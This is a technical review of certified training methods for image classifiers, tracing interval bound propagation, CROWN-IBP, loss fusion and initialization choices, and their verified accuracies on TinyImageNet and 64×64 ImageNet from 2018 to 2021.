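# Certified training results on TinyImageNet and 64×64 ImageNet

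## The datasets, the guarantee and how certified accuracy is measured

Certified training is a family of methods for training image classifiers whose answers a computer program can afterwards prove to be stable. A neural network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after changes to the pixels that a person would never notice. These altered images are called adversarial examples. Researchers test most defences against them by attacking the network, and treat it as robust if the attacks fail, but stronger attacks have often succeeded later. A certificate proves that the network gives the same label to every image within a fixed distance of a given photograph, including images that no attacker has tried.

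Networks that allow such proofs classify ordinary photographs less accurately than other networks do, and checking a single photograph can take many minutes. The hardest datasets on which researchers regularly report certified results are TinyImageNet and ImageNet64. Both consist of photographs from ImageNet, shrunk to 64×64 pixels. ImageNet was for years the main test collection in computer vision. In almost all of these results, each pixel value may change by at most 1/255, one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

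### The datasets

Papers on certified training usually also report results on CIFAR-10, an older and easier dataset of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cars and frogs.

TinyImageNet began in Stanford's course on neural networks for vision, which offered it in 2015 to students who had no project idea of their own. Stanford CS231n's *Course Project* page describes a scoring server and a class leaderboard for these students. The dataset keeps 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Olympus' *Tiny ImageNet*, a documentation page for a software library, repeats the official description: each class has 500 training images, 50 validation images and 50 test images, and the test labels are withheld. Certified accuracies on TinyImageNet refer to the 10,000 validation images because nobody outside the course could score a network on the test images.

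That substitution may matter. Boin's student report from the course, *Tiny ImageNet Challenge*, describes an ensemble of eleven networks that correctly classified 49.0% of the validation images but only 44.0% of the test images. Boin attributed the gap to having tuned the networks on the validation images, but admitted that this explanation was unconvincing; the two sets of images may simply differ. Most certified training papers also tune on the validation images.

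*A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced ImageNet64 as a test that was as varied as ImageNet but needed little enough computation for quick experiments. Training a strong network on the full-size images took several months of GPU time, and CIFAR-10 left little room for improvement, since the best networks had 3% error against about 6% for a trained human. ImageNet64 keeps every ImageNet class and image and reduces only the resolution, to 64×64 pixels. Networks for full-size ImageNet usually take 224×224 pixels, about twelve times as many. Even so, a large network with ordinary training classified 67.7% of the 64×64 validation images correctly, after 22 days on one GPU. This shows that low resolution alone does not make the task hopeless, and it gives a useful comparison for the certified results.

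De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, give the sizes of all three datasets as certified training uses them:

| Dataset | Classes | Resolution | Training images | Evaluation images | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32 | 50,000 | 10,000 (test) | 10% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64×64 | 100,000 | 10,000 (validation) | 0.5% |
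| ImageNet64 | 1,000 | 64×64 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 (validation) | 0.1% |

TinyImageNet has many classes but only 500 training images for each, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The last column of the table is also the baseline for certified accuracy. A classifier that always answers "goldfish" is right on 0.1% of ImageNet64, and its certified accuracy is also 0.1% because no change to the pixels can alter its answer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) use this baseline in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* when they call a result on ImageNet64 non-vacuous.

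### The guarantee

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image x, computes a score f_i(x) for each class i, and predicts the class with the highest score. We write y for the correct class.

The permitted images form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, which contains every image x′ with |x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε for every pixel value j, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values (red, green and blue for each pixel), and all of them may change at once, independently of each other. At ε = 1/255, each value can go up one level, down one level or stay the same. Counting only these whole steps, the ball around a typical photograph contains about 3^12,288 images, a number with more than 5,800 digits. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof has to treat the ball as a whole.

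The quantity to bound is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of another class:

m_i(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_i(x′)

If every margin (999 per image on ImageNet64) stays above zero everywhere in the ball, no permitted change can alter the prediction. It is therefore enough to check that the smallest value any margin takes in the ball is positive. Computing that value exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and every known exact method can, in bad cases, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

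The guarantee applies to one network on one image. It also requires the network to classify the image correctly, so a stable but wrong prediction does not count toward certified accuracy.

### Standard, adversarial and certified accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. The other two measures give a lower and an upper bound on the share of images that it classifies correctly at every point in the ball.

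Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the ball and computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the training loss, which measures how wrong the scores are. It then moves every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit, and repeats these steps. PGD is often run from several starting points.

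PGD can miss adversarial examples. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a small network still classified as an eight after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, so it counted as safe under adversarial accuracy. An exhaustive search of the same ball then found an image that the network classified as a two.

Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a verifier has proved that the network answers correctly everywhere in the ball. Some papers give the verified error instead, which is one minus this share. Certified accuracy can never exceed adversarial accuracy on the same images. If a proof exists, the ball contains no image that the network misclassifies, so no attack can succeed. But an attack may also fail when the ball does contain such an image. The true share of robust images therefore lies between the two figures.

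How wide the gap is depends almost entirely on the training. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, trained the same seven-layer network on TinyImageNet in several ways, with these results at a radius of 1/255:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On images altered by PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
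| On interval bounds (IBP) | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |

For the second network, only about two images in 10,000 survived the attack but were not certified. For the first, almost none of the images that survived the attack were certified. This "about 0%" does not show that the first network is fragile. The verifier could not settle its images within 1,000 seconds each, and Mao and colleagues stopped after the first ten. The first network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it. Certified training is meant to close this gap between robustness under attack and robustness that can be proved.

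All of these certificates are deterministic. They have no probability of error, barring a bug in the verifier or a rounding error, and they apply to the network itself, without added noise. Randomized smoothing, a prominent rival approach, adds random noise to an image many times, takes a vote among the predictions and derives a guarantee that holds with high probability. De Palma and colleagues exclude such methods because their guarantees are probabilistic, and the two kinds of results do not belong in one ranking.

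### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs about as little computation as any method of bounding a margin, and most of the training methods with good results on the 64×64 datasets build on it.

A typical network alternates two kinds of step. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. A ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. IBP carries an interval for each neuron through both. Suppose the inputs of an affine layer lie in intervals with centres μ and radii r. The outputs then lie in intervals with

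centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. A negative weight flips an interval but stretches it just as much as a positive one, hence the absolute values. In the first layer μ is the image itself and every entry of r is ε. The ReLU is simpler still: since its output never falls when its input rises, an interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. At the far end of the network each margin has an interval too, and if the lower ends are all above zero, the image has its certificate. Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two ordinary runs of the network.

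Mao and colleagues give the example 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], so the ReLU's output lies in [0, 2], and the function's output also lies in [0, 2]. In this case the interval bounds match the function's exact range.

IBP's bounds can be much wider than the true range, though. For example, if two neurons both equal x, where x lies between −ε and ε, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true output is always 0. With weights 1 and −1 and a radius of ε for each neuron, IBP's formula gives a radius of 2ε and therefore the interval [−2ε, 2ε]. IBP tracks the range of each neuron but not the relations between neurons, so it allows for the first being ε while the second is −ε, which is impossible because they are equal. In a real network, thousands of neurons depend on the same pixels, and the excess width compounds from layer to layer.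 Mao and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that it grows exponentially with depth.

Some of the slack is easy to remove. The last layer of a classifier is affine, and so is the subtraction that turns scores into margins, so Gowal and colleagues merge the two into a single affine step before they compute any interval. In the toy example, merging "copy x twice" with "subtract the copies" gives a single weight of 1 − 1 = 0, and the interval shrinks to the correct answer. The ReLUs between earlier layers prevent the same merging further back in the network.

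The slack in IBP's bounds depends on the network's weights, so training can reduce it. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on IBP bounds, then compared the certified accuracy from IBP with that from an exact solver, which needs far more computation. For their CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255, IBP gave 31.6% and the exact solver gave 32.0%. At 2/255, the figures were 44.1% and 50.0%. That gap of nearly six points came from the verifier alone, so differences in certified accuracy between papers may partly reflect which verifier each used.

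### Incomplete verifiers, branch and bound, and the clock

IBP is an incomplete verifier, which means it either produces a proof or reaches no conclusion. If its lower bound on a margin is negative, the ball may contain a harmful image, or the bound may just be loose. CROWN is the best known of several tighter incomplete verifiers. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and so bounds the output by linear functions of the input, whereas IBP keeps only a pair of numbers per neuron. With these linear functions, the two copies of x in the toy example cancel as they should. CROWN requires more computation than IBP and still leaves many cases undecided.

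A complete verifier settles every question given enough time. The usual method is branch and bound, and De Palma and colleagues describe a typical version. Their program first tries IBP and CROWN, which are quick and often suffice. If they fail, it picks an ambiguous ReLU, one whose input could be either negative or positive somewhere in the ball, and splits the problem in two. In one case the input is at least zero and the ReLU passes it on unchanged; in the other the input is at most zero and the output is zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter. A case is finished when all its margins have positive lower bounds. The program splits the remaining cases again on another ReLU, and meanwhile runs attacks to look for a harmful image, which would end the search with a refutation.

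Thirty ambiguous ReLUs allow more than a billion combinations, and these networks have far more than thirty, so checking every case can take too long. Researchers therefore set a time limit per image. An image that reaches the limit counts as a failure, just as if an attack had succeeded, because certified accuracy includes only images whose robustness has been proved. This convention can only understate robustness, and sometimes does so by very little. For one small network on handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues had between 3 and 58 timeouts in 10,000 images, depending on the radius.

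A certified accuracy is therefore a joint result of a network, a verifier and a time limit. The limits differ a good deal:

| Work | Complete verifier | Limit per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | Gurobi, a commercial solver | 600 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | OVAL | 1,800 seconds |
| Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 1,000 seconds |
| Kaulen and colleagues | αβ-CROWN | 1,000 seconds |

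The first row does not apply to ImageNet64, where Gowal and colleagues found the solver too slow and reported only IBP bounds. The time limits are also not directly comparable across rows, because the hardware differed. De Palma and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Nvidia Titan cards, while Kaulen and colleagues used the much faster H100, which gets through more cases in the same time. With everything else fixed, a longer limit or a faster card can add proofs but cannot remove any, so either gives a small advantage in comparisons. Mao and colleagues complain that papers often compare their own results with figures quoted from older work despite such differences.

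Kaulen and colleagues found that they could cut the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10 and still identify essentially the same best configurations. On TinyImageNet they needed 250 seconds. Certified accuracies rose slightly with more time, so a short limit is good enough for choosing between networks but less good for a final figure. It also saves considerable time. With the full 1,000 seconds, verifying the TinyImageNet networks from one of the two leading training methods took 37 seconds per image on average, or roughly 104 hours on one GPU to verify one network on the 10,000 validation images. The average is far below the limit because most images are easy to prove or refute. If every image ran to the limit, the same job would take 116 days, and the 50,000 images of ImageNet64 would take more than a year and a half.

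### Which images count

Because verification takes so much computation, researchers sometimes verify only part of a dataset. Gowal and colleagues report their ImageNet64 result on 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images. De Palma and colleagues use the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to study how one training setting affects the different accuracies. The "about 0%" cited earlier for the PGD-trained network is based on ten images. Kaulen and colleagues refer to 10,000 test images for TinyImageNet, but these are presumably the validation images that everyone else uses, since the dataset's makers never released labels for the test set.

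The number of images limits how precisely results can be compared. For a certified accuracy around 20%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of images is about 0.8 percentage points with 10,000 images and about 2.5 points with 1,000. Two networks tested on the same images share much of this sampling error, so a smaller difference between them can still be real. Training adds more noise, because the same recipe gives a slightly different network with each random seed. Kaulen and colleagues trained each method with three seeds, found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, and treated only larger differences from earlier results as significant.

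## 2018 to 2020: the first certified results on 64×64 images

Until late 2018, researchers tried certified training only on CIFAR-10 and easier datasets. Most of the competing methods relied on bounds tighter than IBP's, which took too long to compute for anything larger. Gowal and colleagues timed one such method, by Wong and colleagues, on a small network for handwritten digits. One epoch, a single pass through the training images, took two minutes with that method, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and 1.5 seconds with ordinary training. The first certificates for ImageNet photographs therefore came from IBP, whose bounds were the loosest in use but the fastest to compute.

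### Training on interval bounds

Image classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that is close to zero when the correct class scores far above the others and grows as they catch up. In terms of the margins m_i, the cross-entropy of one image is

log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)),

with one term in the sum for each wrong class. A margin of 5 adds less than 0.01 to the sum, while a margin of −5 adds about 148.

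IBP supplies a lower bound b_i on each margin that holds everywhere in the ball. Gowal and colleagues put these bounds in place of the margins, which gives

log(1 + Σ exp(−b_i)).

No image in the ball can have a higher cross-entropy than this, so training that reduces this number lowers an upper limit on the loss any attack within the ball can cause. Training on images altered by PGD doesn't guarantee such a limit, since PGD can miss the worst image in the ball.

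The full training loss mixes the ordinary cross-entropy with the worst-case one:

L = κ · log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)) + (1 − κ) · log(1 + Σ exp(−b_i)).

At κ = 1 this is ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues start there and slowly lower κ to 1/2, which they found helps the network keep more of its standard accuracy.

The radius ε must also increase slowly from zero. In an untrained network the intervals are so wide that the b_i are very negative, and training can easily reduce the loss by shrinking the weights until every class gets about the same score, whatever the image. With a radius near zero the bounds are almost exact, so the network can learn to classify first and adapt as the ball grows. When Gowal and colleagues trained on handwritten digits at a large radius without the gradual increase, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy. Always answering "one" gives the same accuracy, because 1,135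 of the 10,000 test digits are ones.

### The first ImageNet64 result

For ImageNet64 they chose a WideResNet-10-10, a network ten layers deep with ten times the usual number of filters per layer and shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. It had 8 million weights and 1.8 million hidden neurons, almost eight times as many neurons as their largest CIFAR-10 network. They trained it for 160 epochs on 32 Google TPU cores, with 10,000 steps of ordinary training, 100,000 steps in which κ fell and the radius rose, and 90,000 steps at the final values. The network took in only 56×56 pixels of each image, a random crop during training and the centre during testing.

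At a radius of 1/255 it had a standard error of 84.04% and a verified error of 93.87% on 10,000 validation images, which makes 6.13% certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues also trained networks in the ordinary way and on PGD images. Converted from errors to accuracies, the results are:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.16% | 0.00% | no useful bound |
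| On images altered by PGD | 48.48% | 29.97% | no useful bound |
| On interval bounds (IBP) | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

The 6.13% amounts to 613 photographs. A classifier that ignores its input would get about ten right, so the certificates are not an artefact, but IBP training greatly reduced the network's standard accuracy. The network trained on PGD images kept nearly all of its standard accuracy and withstood the attack on more than three times as many images as the IBP network did.

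The figure is also conservative, since the certificates come from IBP alone. Another 2.99% of the images withstood the attack but were not certified.

Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that their accuracy was far below that of the best ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which by then had an error of 16.1%. They wrote that bigger networks should do better, because IBP training uses up much of a network's capacity, but that in bigger networks the intervals grow extremely large early in training. They suggested that tighter bounds, which are slower to compute, might help at that stage.

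### CROWN-IBP and the cost of many classes

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP. The method combines IBP with CROWN, a tighter verifier introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018).

CROWN works backwards from the output. A margin is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer, plus a constant, and each of those outputs is the ReLU of some input z. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The ReLU then lies below the straight line that joins its two end points,

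ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and above both the line 0 and the line z. CROWN uses z as the lower line if u is larger than |l|, and 0 otherwise. To find a lower bound on the margin, it substitutes the lower line for every neuron with a positive weight and the upper line for every neuron with a negative weight. The result is linear in the inputs z, which are themselves weighted sums of the outputs one layer further back, so CROWN can make the same substitution there. It carries on until it reaches the pixels. The minimum of a linear function over the ball is easy to find: each pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the result.

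In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), Xu, Shi and colleagues work through a toy network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. IBP gives a lower bound of −56 on its output, and the backward method gives −42. The true minimum is −33.

The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN needs an interval for every hidden neuron before it can start. The original version computes these intervals by running the same backward procedure from each neuron. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, this took about a minute per image on one processor core. Training needs fresh bounds for every image in every epoch, and at that speed one pass through the 100,000 training images of TinyImageNet would take about 69 days. CROWN-IBP instead takes the hidden neurons' intervals from IBP and runs the backward procedure only from the margins.

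The training loss stays the same as before, except that each b_i is now a blend:

b_i = (1 − β) · (IBP bound) + β · (CROWN-IBP bound).

Zhang and colleagues usually start with β = 1 and lower it to 0 while the radius grows, so that by the end they train on plain IBP bounds. Two observations support dropping the linear bounds. First, when they trained a network with an older method based purely on linear bounds, its weights did not grow, and began to shrink as the radius increased, while the verified error climbed. They conjecture that such training restricts the network too much. Second, linear bounds are sometimes looser than IBP bounds. For a small CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at radius 8/255, IBP gave a verified error of 73.34% and CROWN gave 82.68%. CROWN's lower bound on a ReLU can be the line z, which can be negative even though a ReLU's output never is. In a network whose weights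 have adapted to IBP, this can loosen the bounds more than CROWN tightens them elsewhere.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP with β kept at 1 throughout reduced the verified error from the 55.88% of Gowal and colleagues to 46.03%. Both figures were computed with IBP-type bounds. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached 66.94%, against 70.81% for the best IBP run in the same paper. These were large gains, but the experiments covered only MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each.

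The number of classes matters because each margin has its own weights in the last layer, and therefore its own choice of upper and lower lines in the earlier layers. The backward pass must compute a separate row of coefficients for each margin, so with K classes it takes about K times as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. This is manageable with 10 classes, but TinyImageNet has 200 and ImageNet64 has 1,000.

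Memory is just as much of a problem, because training must store one coefficient per neuron per margin. For a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons and 1,000 classes, that comes to 1.8 billion numbers, or about 7 gigabytes, per image. Training normally processes a hundred or more images at once.

### Loss fusion

Xu and colleagues got rid of the factor K with a technique they call loss fusion. Training never uses the individual margins for anything except the cross-entropy, and the cross-entropy is a single number. So they define

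S(x′) = 1 + Σ exp(−m_i(x′)),

which makes the cross-entropy at x′ equal to log S(x′). They then treat S as if it were the network's only output and run the backward procedure once, from there. Because the logarithm never falls when its input rises, an upper bound on S over the ball gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It does have to be an upper bound, since a lower bound on S would leave the worst case open. (The main text of the paper speaks of a lower bound at this point, but the proof in its appendix has the upper bound.)

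What remains is to find a linear upper bound for the exponentials. The graph of exp curves upwards, so between any two of its points it lies below the chord, the straight line that joins them. If −m_i lies between l and u, then

exp(−m_i) ≤ e^l + (e^u − e^l)/(u − l) · (−m_i − l).

The sum of these chords is a linear function of the margins, which are linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer. The sum can therefore be written as one row of coefficients on those outputs, and the backward procedure propagates only that row to the pixels. Apart from the last layer, the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of classes.

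A chord is also a tighter bound. CROWN-IBP puts separate margin bounds into the cross-entropy, which amounts to replacing each exponential with its largest possible value, e^u, and the chord never exceeds e^u.

Take three classes and suppose that the two margins are x and −x, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. Each margin can fall to −1, so bounding them separately gives a worst-case loss of

log(1 + e + e) = log(1 + 2e) ≈ 1.86.

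But the two margins cannot both be −1, since one rises as the other falls. The chord of exp between −1 and 1 has the value (e + 1/e)/2 in the middle and a slope of (e − 1/e)/2. In the sum of the two chords the slopes cancel, which leaves e + 1/e whatever x is. The bound becomes

log(1 + e + 1/e) ≈ 1.41.

This is the true maximum, because the cross-entropy takes exactly this value at x = 1 and at x = −1.

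Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser than the separate one if both start from the same margin intervals. They acknowledge in the appendix that in practice the intervals differ. CROWN-IBP finds its margin bounds with the tight backward procedure. Loss fusion cannot do that without bringing back the factor K, so it takes the margin intervals from IBP. Suppose that in the example IBP could only bound each margin between −2 and 2. The chords would then add up to e² + 1/e² ≈ 7.52, and the fused bound would be log(8.52) ≈ 2.14, which is worse than 1.86. The theorem therefore does not show whether loss fusion loosens the bound in a real network, and the argument for using it depends on its speed and results.

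### Time and memory

The same paper introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that derives linear bounds automatically for almost any network, much as standard libraries derive gradients. Earlier groups had worked out the bounds by hand for each type of network. The library let Xu and colleagues compare four designs: CNN7, which is a plain seven-layer convolutional network, and DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt, which have extra connections between layers.

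They measured the time per epoch and the memory on four consumer graphics cards with 44 GB between them. On TinyImageNet, with 100 images per training step, the figures were:

| Network | Ordinary training | IBP | Linear bounds without loss fusion | Linear bounds with loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 57 s, 4.22 GB | 112 s, 7.12 GB | out of memory | 163 s, 10.57 GB |
| DenseNet | 135 s, 8.55 GB | 319 s, 20.55 GB | out of memory | 514 s, 34.81 GB |
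| WideResNet | 133 s, 10.91 GB | 408 s, 24.05 GB | out of memory | 636 s, 39.08 GB |
| ResNeXt | 93 s, 4.31 GB | 191 s, 7.05 GB | out of memory | 338 s, 11.66 GB |

Training with loss fusion takes three to five times as long as ordinary training and less than twice as long as IBP. Without loss fusion, none of the four networks fits in memory. DenseNet and WideResNet ran out of memory without it even on CIFAR-10, with only ten classes and 256 images per step.

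In a second comparison, each method used as many images per step as memory allowed. CNN7 could then train on TinyImageNet without loss fusion, but only with 12 images at a time and at 4,344 seconds per epoch. That is 196 times as long as ordinary training, close to the factor of 200 expected from the number of classes, although some of the delay must come from the tiny batches. With loss fusion, an epoch took 98 seconds. At these speeds, the 400 epochs that use the tight bounds would take 11 hours with loss fusion, compared with 20 days for CROWN-IBP without it. DenseNet and WideResNet did not run without loss fusion, even with a single image per card.

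The speed-up is 44-fold for CNN7 and 47-fold for ResNeXt, and the auto_LiRPA documentation gives a figure of about 50. The paper's introduction overstates the improvement as two orders of magnitude.

### TinyImageNet: 15.86%

Xu and colleagues trained each of the four networks on TinyImageNet twice, once with IBP and once with loss fusion, and kept all other settings the same. Training ran for 800 epochs. The first 100 were ordinary training. Over the next 400, the radius grew to slightly more than 1/255 while β fell from 1 to 0, and the last 300 used IBP bounds alone. The tight bounds were therefore used only while the radius was growing, which is the difficult part of training. They also used IBP to compute all the final certificates.

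| Network | Standard error, IBP | Standard error, loss fusion | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 78.54% | 78.42% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
| DenseNet | 78.40% | 77.96% | 86.87% | 85.44% |
| WideResNet | 73.54% | 72.18% | 85.15% | 84.14% |
| ResNeXt | 78.94% | 78.58% | 87.70% | 86.95% |

The best network, the WideResNet with loss fusion, has a certified accuracy of 15.86% and a standard accuracy of 27.82%.

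Loss fusion lowered the verified error of all four networks, by 0.65 to 1.43 points. These differences are small given how much the random seed alone can change a result, and the table doesn't report variation across seeds. Chance alone is unlikely to explain an improvement in all four networks, but the size of each gain is uncertain. The choice of network mattered more, since a WideResNet trained with plain IBP beat the other three networks even when they used loss fusion.

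The errors under attack changed little. For the WideResNet, the PGD error was 79.40% with IBP and 79.48% with loss fusion. It also rose slightly for the DenseNet, and it fell by less than 0.4 points for the other two networks. So the tight bounds seem to have made the networks easier to certify, with little change in how well they resist attacks. The best network classified 20.52% of the images correctly under attack, but IBP certified only 15.86%. A complete verifier might have certified more of them.

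An older result may exceed the claimed record. *MixTrain* (2018) reports 19.4% certified and 26.2% standard accuracy on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, after 12 hours of training. The radius was 0.007, or about 1.8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At face value, both the certified accuracy and the radius are larger than those of the record. But the radii may not be comparable. *MixTrain* uses the same radius as earlier work on CIFAR, and some groups at the time measured the radius after normalizing the pixel values, which typically stretches the scale about fourfold. In that case 0.007 would be less than half a grey level. Gowal and colleagues left one group's results out of their main comparison because of this kind of mismatch. Xu and colleagues cite *MixTrain* but list no earlier certified result for TinyImageNet.

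### ImageNet64: 8.73%

On ImageNet64, Xu and colleagues trained only a WideResNet with loss fusion, for 240 epochs on the same four graphics cards. At 1/255, its standard error was 83.77% and its verified error was 91.27%, so certified accuracy rose from 6.13% to 8.73% while standard accuracy stayed at about 16%.

A gain of 2.6 points is too large to come from the choice of test images. It is harder to tell how much of it comes from loss fusion, because Xu and colleagues give no IBP result of their own on this dataset. They compare their network with the figure published in 2018, and the two training recipes differ in number of epochs, learning rate and batch size (110 against 1,024). On TinyImageNet, where both methods used the same recipe, the WideResNet gained only one point, so some of the 2.6 points on ImageNet64 may come from the recipe.

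As on TinyImageNet, accuracy under attack changed less than certified accuracy. The share of images classified correctly under PGD rose from 9.12% to 10.26%, though the attacks in the two papers may differ in strength. IBP certified about two thirds of these images in 2018 and 85% in 2020.

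## 2021: a better initialization makes IBP training short and stable

Xu and colleagues trained for 800 epochs on TinyImageNet and spent half of them raising the radius. Schedules were longer still on CIFAR-10, where the training command in auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper* lowers the learning rate for the last time after 1,700 epochs. Training had to be this slow because interval bounds are extremely loose in a newly initialized network. Zhang and colleagues had already named this looseness as a possible cause of IBP's instability, and they addressed it by using tighter bounds early in training.

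*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) kept IBP's loose bounds and changed the network and the early part of its training. Training took only 80 epochs on TinyImageNet and 160 on CIFAR-10, and still gave lower verified errors than earlier work with the same architecture.

### How fast the intervals grow

In an affine layer, IBP adds up the input radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Before training, the weights are random numbers, usually with mean 0 and some standard deviation σ. If they follow a normal distribution, the average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. A neuron with n inputs therefore has, on average, a radius

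nσ√(2/π)

times as large as that of its inputs.

The ReLU then halves the radius on average. In an untrained network, a neuron's interval is as likely to have its centre at c as at −c. Take the intervals [−1, 3] and [−3, 1], which mirror each other and are both 4 wide. The ReLU turns them into [0, 3] and [0, 1], whose widths add up to 4. The same holds for any mirrored pair: together they keep exactly one full width out of two. One affine layer and its ReLU thus multiply the mean radius by

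nσ/√(2π).

Most ReLU networks start from Kaiming initialization, which sets σ = √(2/n) to keep the ordinary signal about equally strong from layer to layer. With this σ, the intervals grow by a factor of √(n/π) per layer. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs, so the factor is 13.5, and six such layers widen the intervals by a factor of about six million.

CNN7, the network that Shi and colleagues used for their main results, has six hidden layers and an output layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, list the layers of their version, and the growth in each follows from the formula:

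| Hidden layer | Inputs per neuron | Growth under Kaiming initialization |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 64 filters | 27 | 2.9 |
| Convolution, 64 filters | 576 | 13.5 |
| Convolution, 128 filters, stride 2 | 576 | 13.5 |
| Convolution, 128 filters | 1,152 | 19.1 |
| Convolution, 128 filters | 1,152 | 19.1 |
| Fully connected, 512 neurons | 32,768 | 102 |

(A stride of 2 means that the filter moves two pixels at a time, which halves the height and width of the output. The 32,768 inputs are for CIFAR-10 images.)

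The six factors multiply to about 20 million, and the output layer contributes another factor of 25 because no ReLU follows it. At a radius of 1/255, the interval for each class score would extend about two million in either direction, while the scores are around one in size. The worst-case loss would also be in the millions, whereas a network that gives all 200 TinyImageNet classes the same score has a loss of only log 200, about 5.3. This is why early training so easily shrinks the weights. Even at a thousandth of the final radius, the intervals would extend about two thousand in either direction, so earlier schedules raised the radius over hundreds of epochs.

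These estimates leave out batch normalization, which would change them, but measurements also show rapid growth. Müller and colleagues found that most affine layers widened the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, not counting the ReLUs.

### Smaller starting weights

Shi and colleagues choose σ so that the growth factor is exactly one:

σ = √(2π)/n.

For a layer with 576 inputs, this initialization gives the weights a standard deviation of 0.0044, compared with 0.059 under Kaiming initialization. The average interval width then stays the same from layer to layer, regardless of the network's depth.

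In a layer with 576 inputs, the smaller weights keep the intervals from widening but also shrink the ordinary signal 13.5-fold. Kaiming initialization preserves the signal but widens the intervals by the same factor, because rescaling the weights can't change the ratio between the two. The new initialization does reduce the starting loss from the millions to about log 200, so the loss no longer pushes early training overwhelmingly toward shrinking everything. The network still has to learn weights that pass on the differences between images without widening the intervals as much as random weights do.

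The derivation also applies only at the start of training, because the ReLU halves the mean radius only while positive and negative centres are equally common. Müller and colleagues observed that trained networks have more inactive neurons than active ones. A neuron is inactive if its whole interval lies below zero, so the ReLU reduces the interval to a single point. If only a quarter of the neurons are active and the intervals are very narrow, the ReLU leaves a quarter of the mean radius instead of half. Very wide intervals still shrink by about half, since nearly all of them contain zero.

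### Batch normalization before every ReLU

Inactive neurons thus make the bounds tighter, and IBP training can reduce its loss by switching neurons off. But an inactive neuron outputs zero throughout the ball around an image and passes back no gradient for that image. If too many neurons are inactive, the network has few left to tell 200 classes apart. Shi and colleagues attribute IBP's long training schedules to this imbalance and the exploding intervals.

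They counter it with batch normalization, a standard component of image classifiers that earlier certified training had not used in every layer. For each channel, it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation s of the values z in the current batch of images, and replaces z with

γ(z − μ)/s + β,

where γ and β are numbers that the network learns. Since β starts at zero, this centres the values on zero, and roughly half of them are positive. For IBP, batch normalization is one more affine step: it multiplies each radius by |γ|/s. Müller and colleagues, who follow Shi and colleagues in this, take μ and s from the unperturbed images, so the bounds themselves do not affect the normalization.

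Batch normalization removes the new initialization's effect on interval width before the first training step. It divides the radius by the standard deviation s, and both are proportional to σ, so σ cancels. The intervals are therefore equally wide whichever σ the weights started with, and they still grow quickly from layer to layer.

The smaller weights probably still help because of how Adam updates them. Müller and colleagues use this optimizer with most of the other settings from Shi and colleagues. In each of its first steps, Adam changes every weight by about the learning rate, here 0.0005, almost regardless of the gradient's size. That is more than a tenth of a typical weight under the new initialization, but less than a hundredth under Kaiming initialization, so a network that starts with small weights can move away from its random, loosely bounded state much faster.

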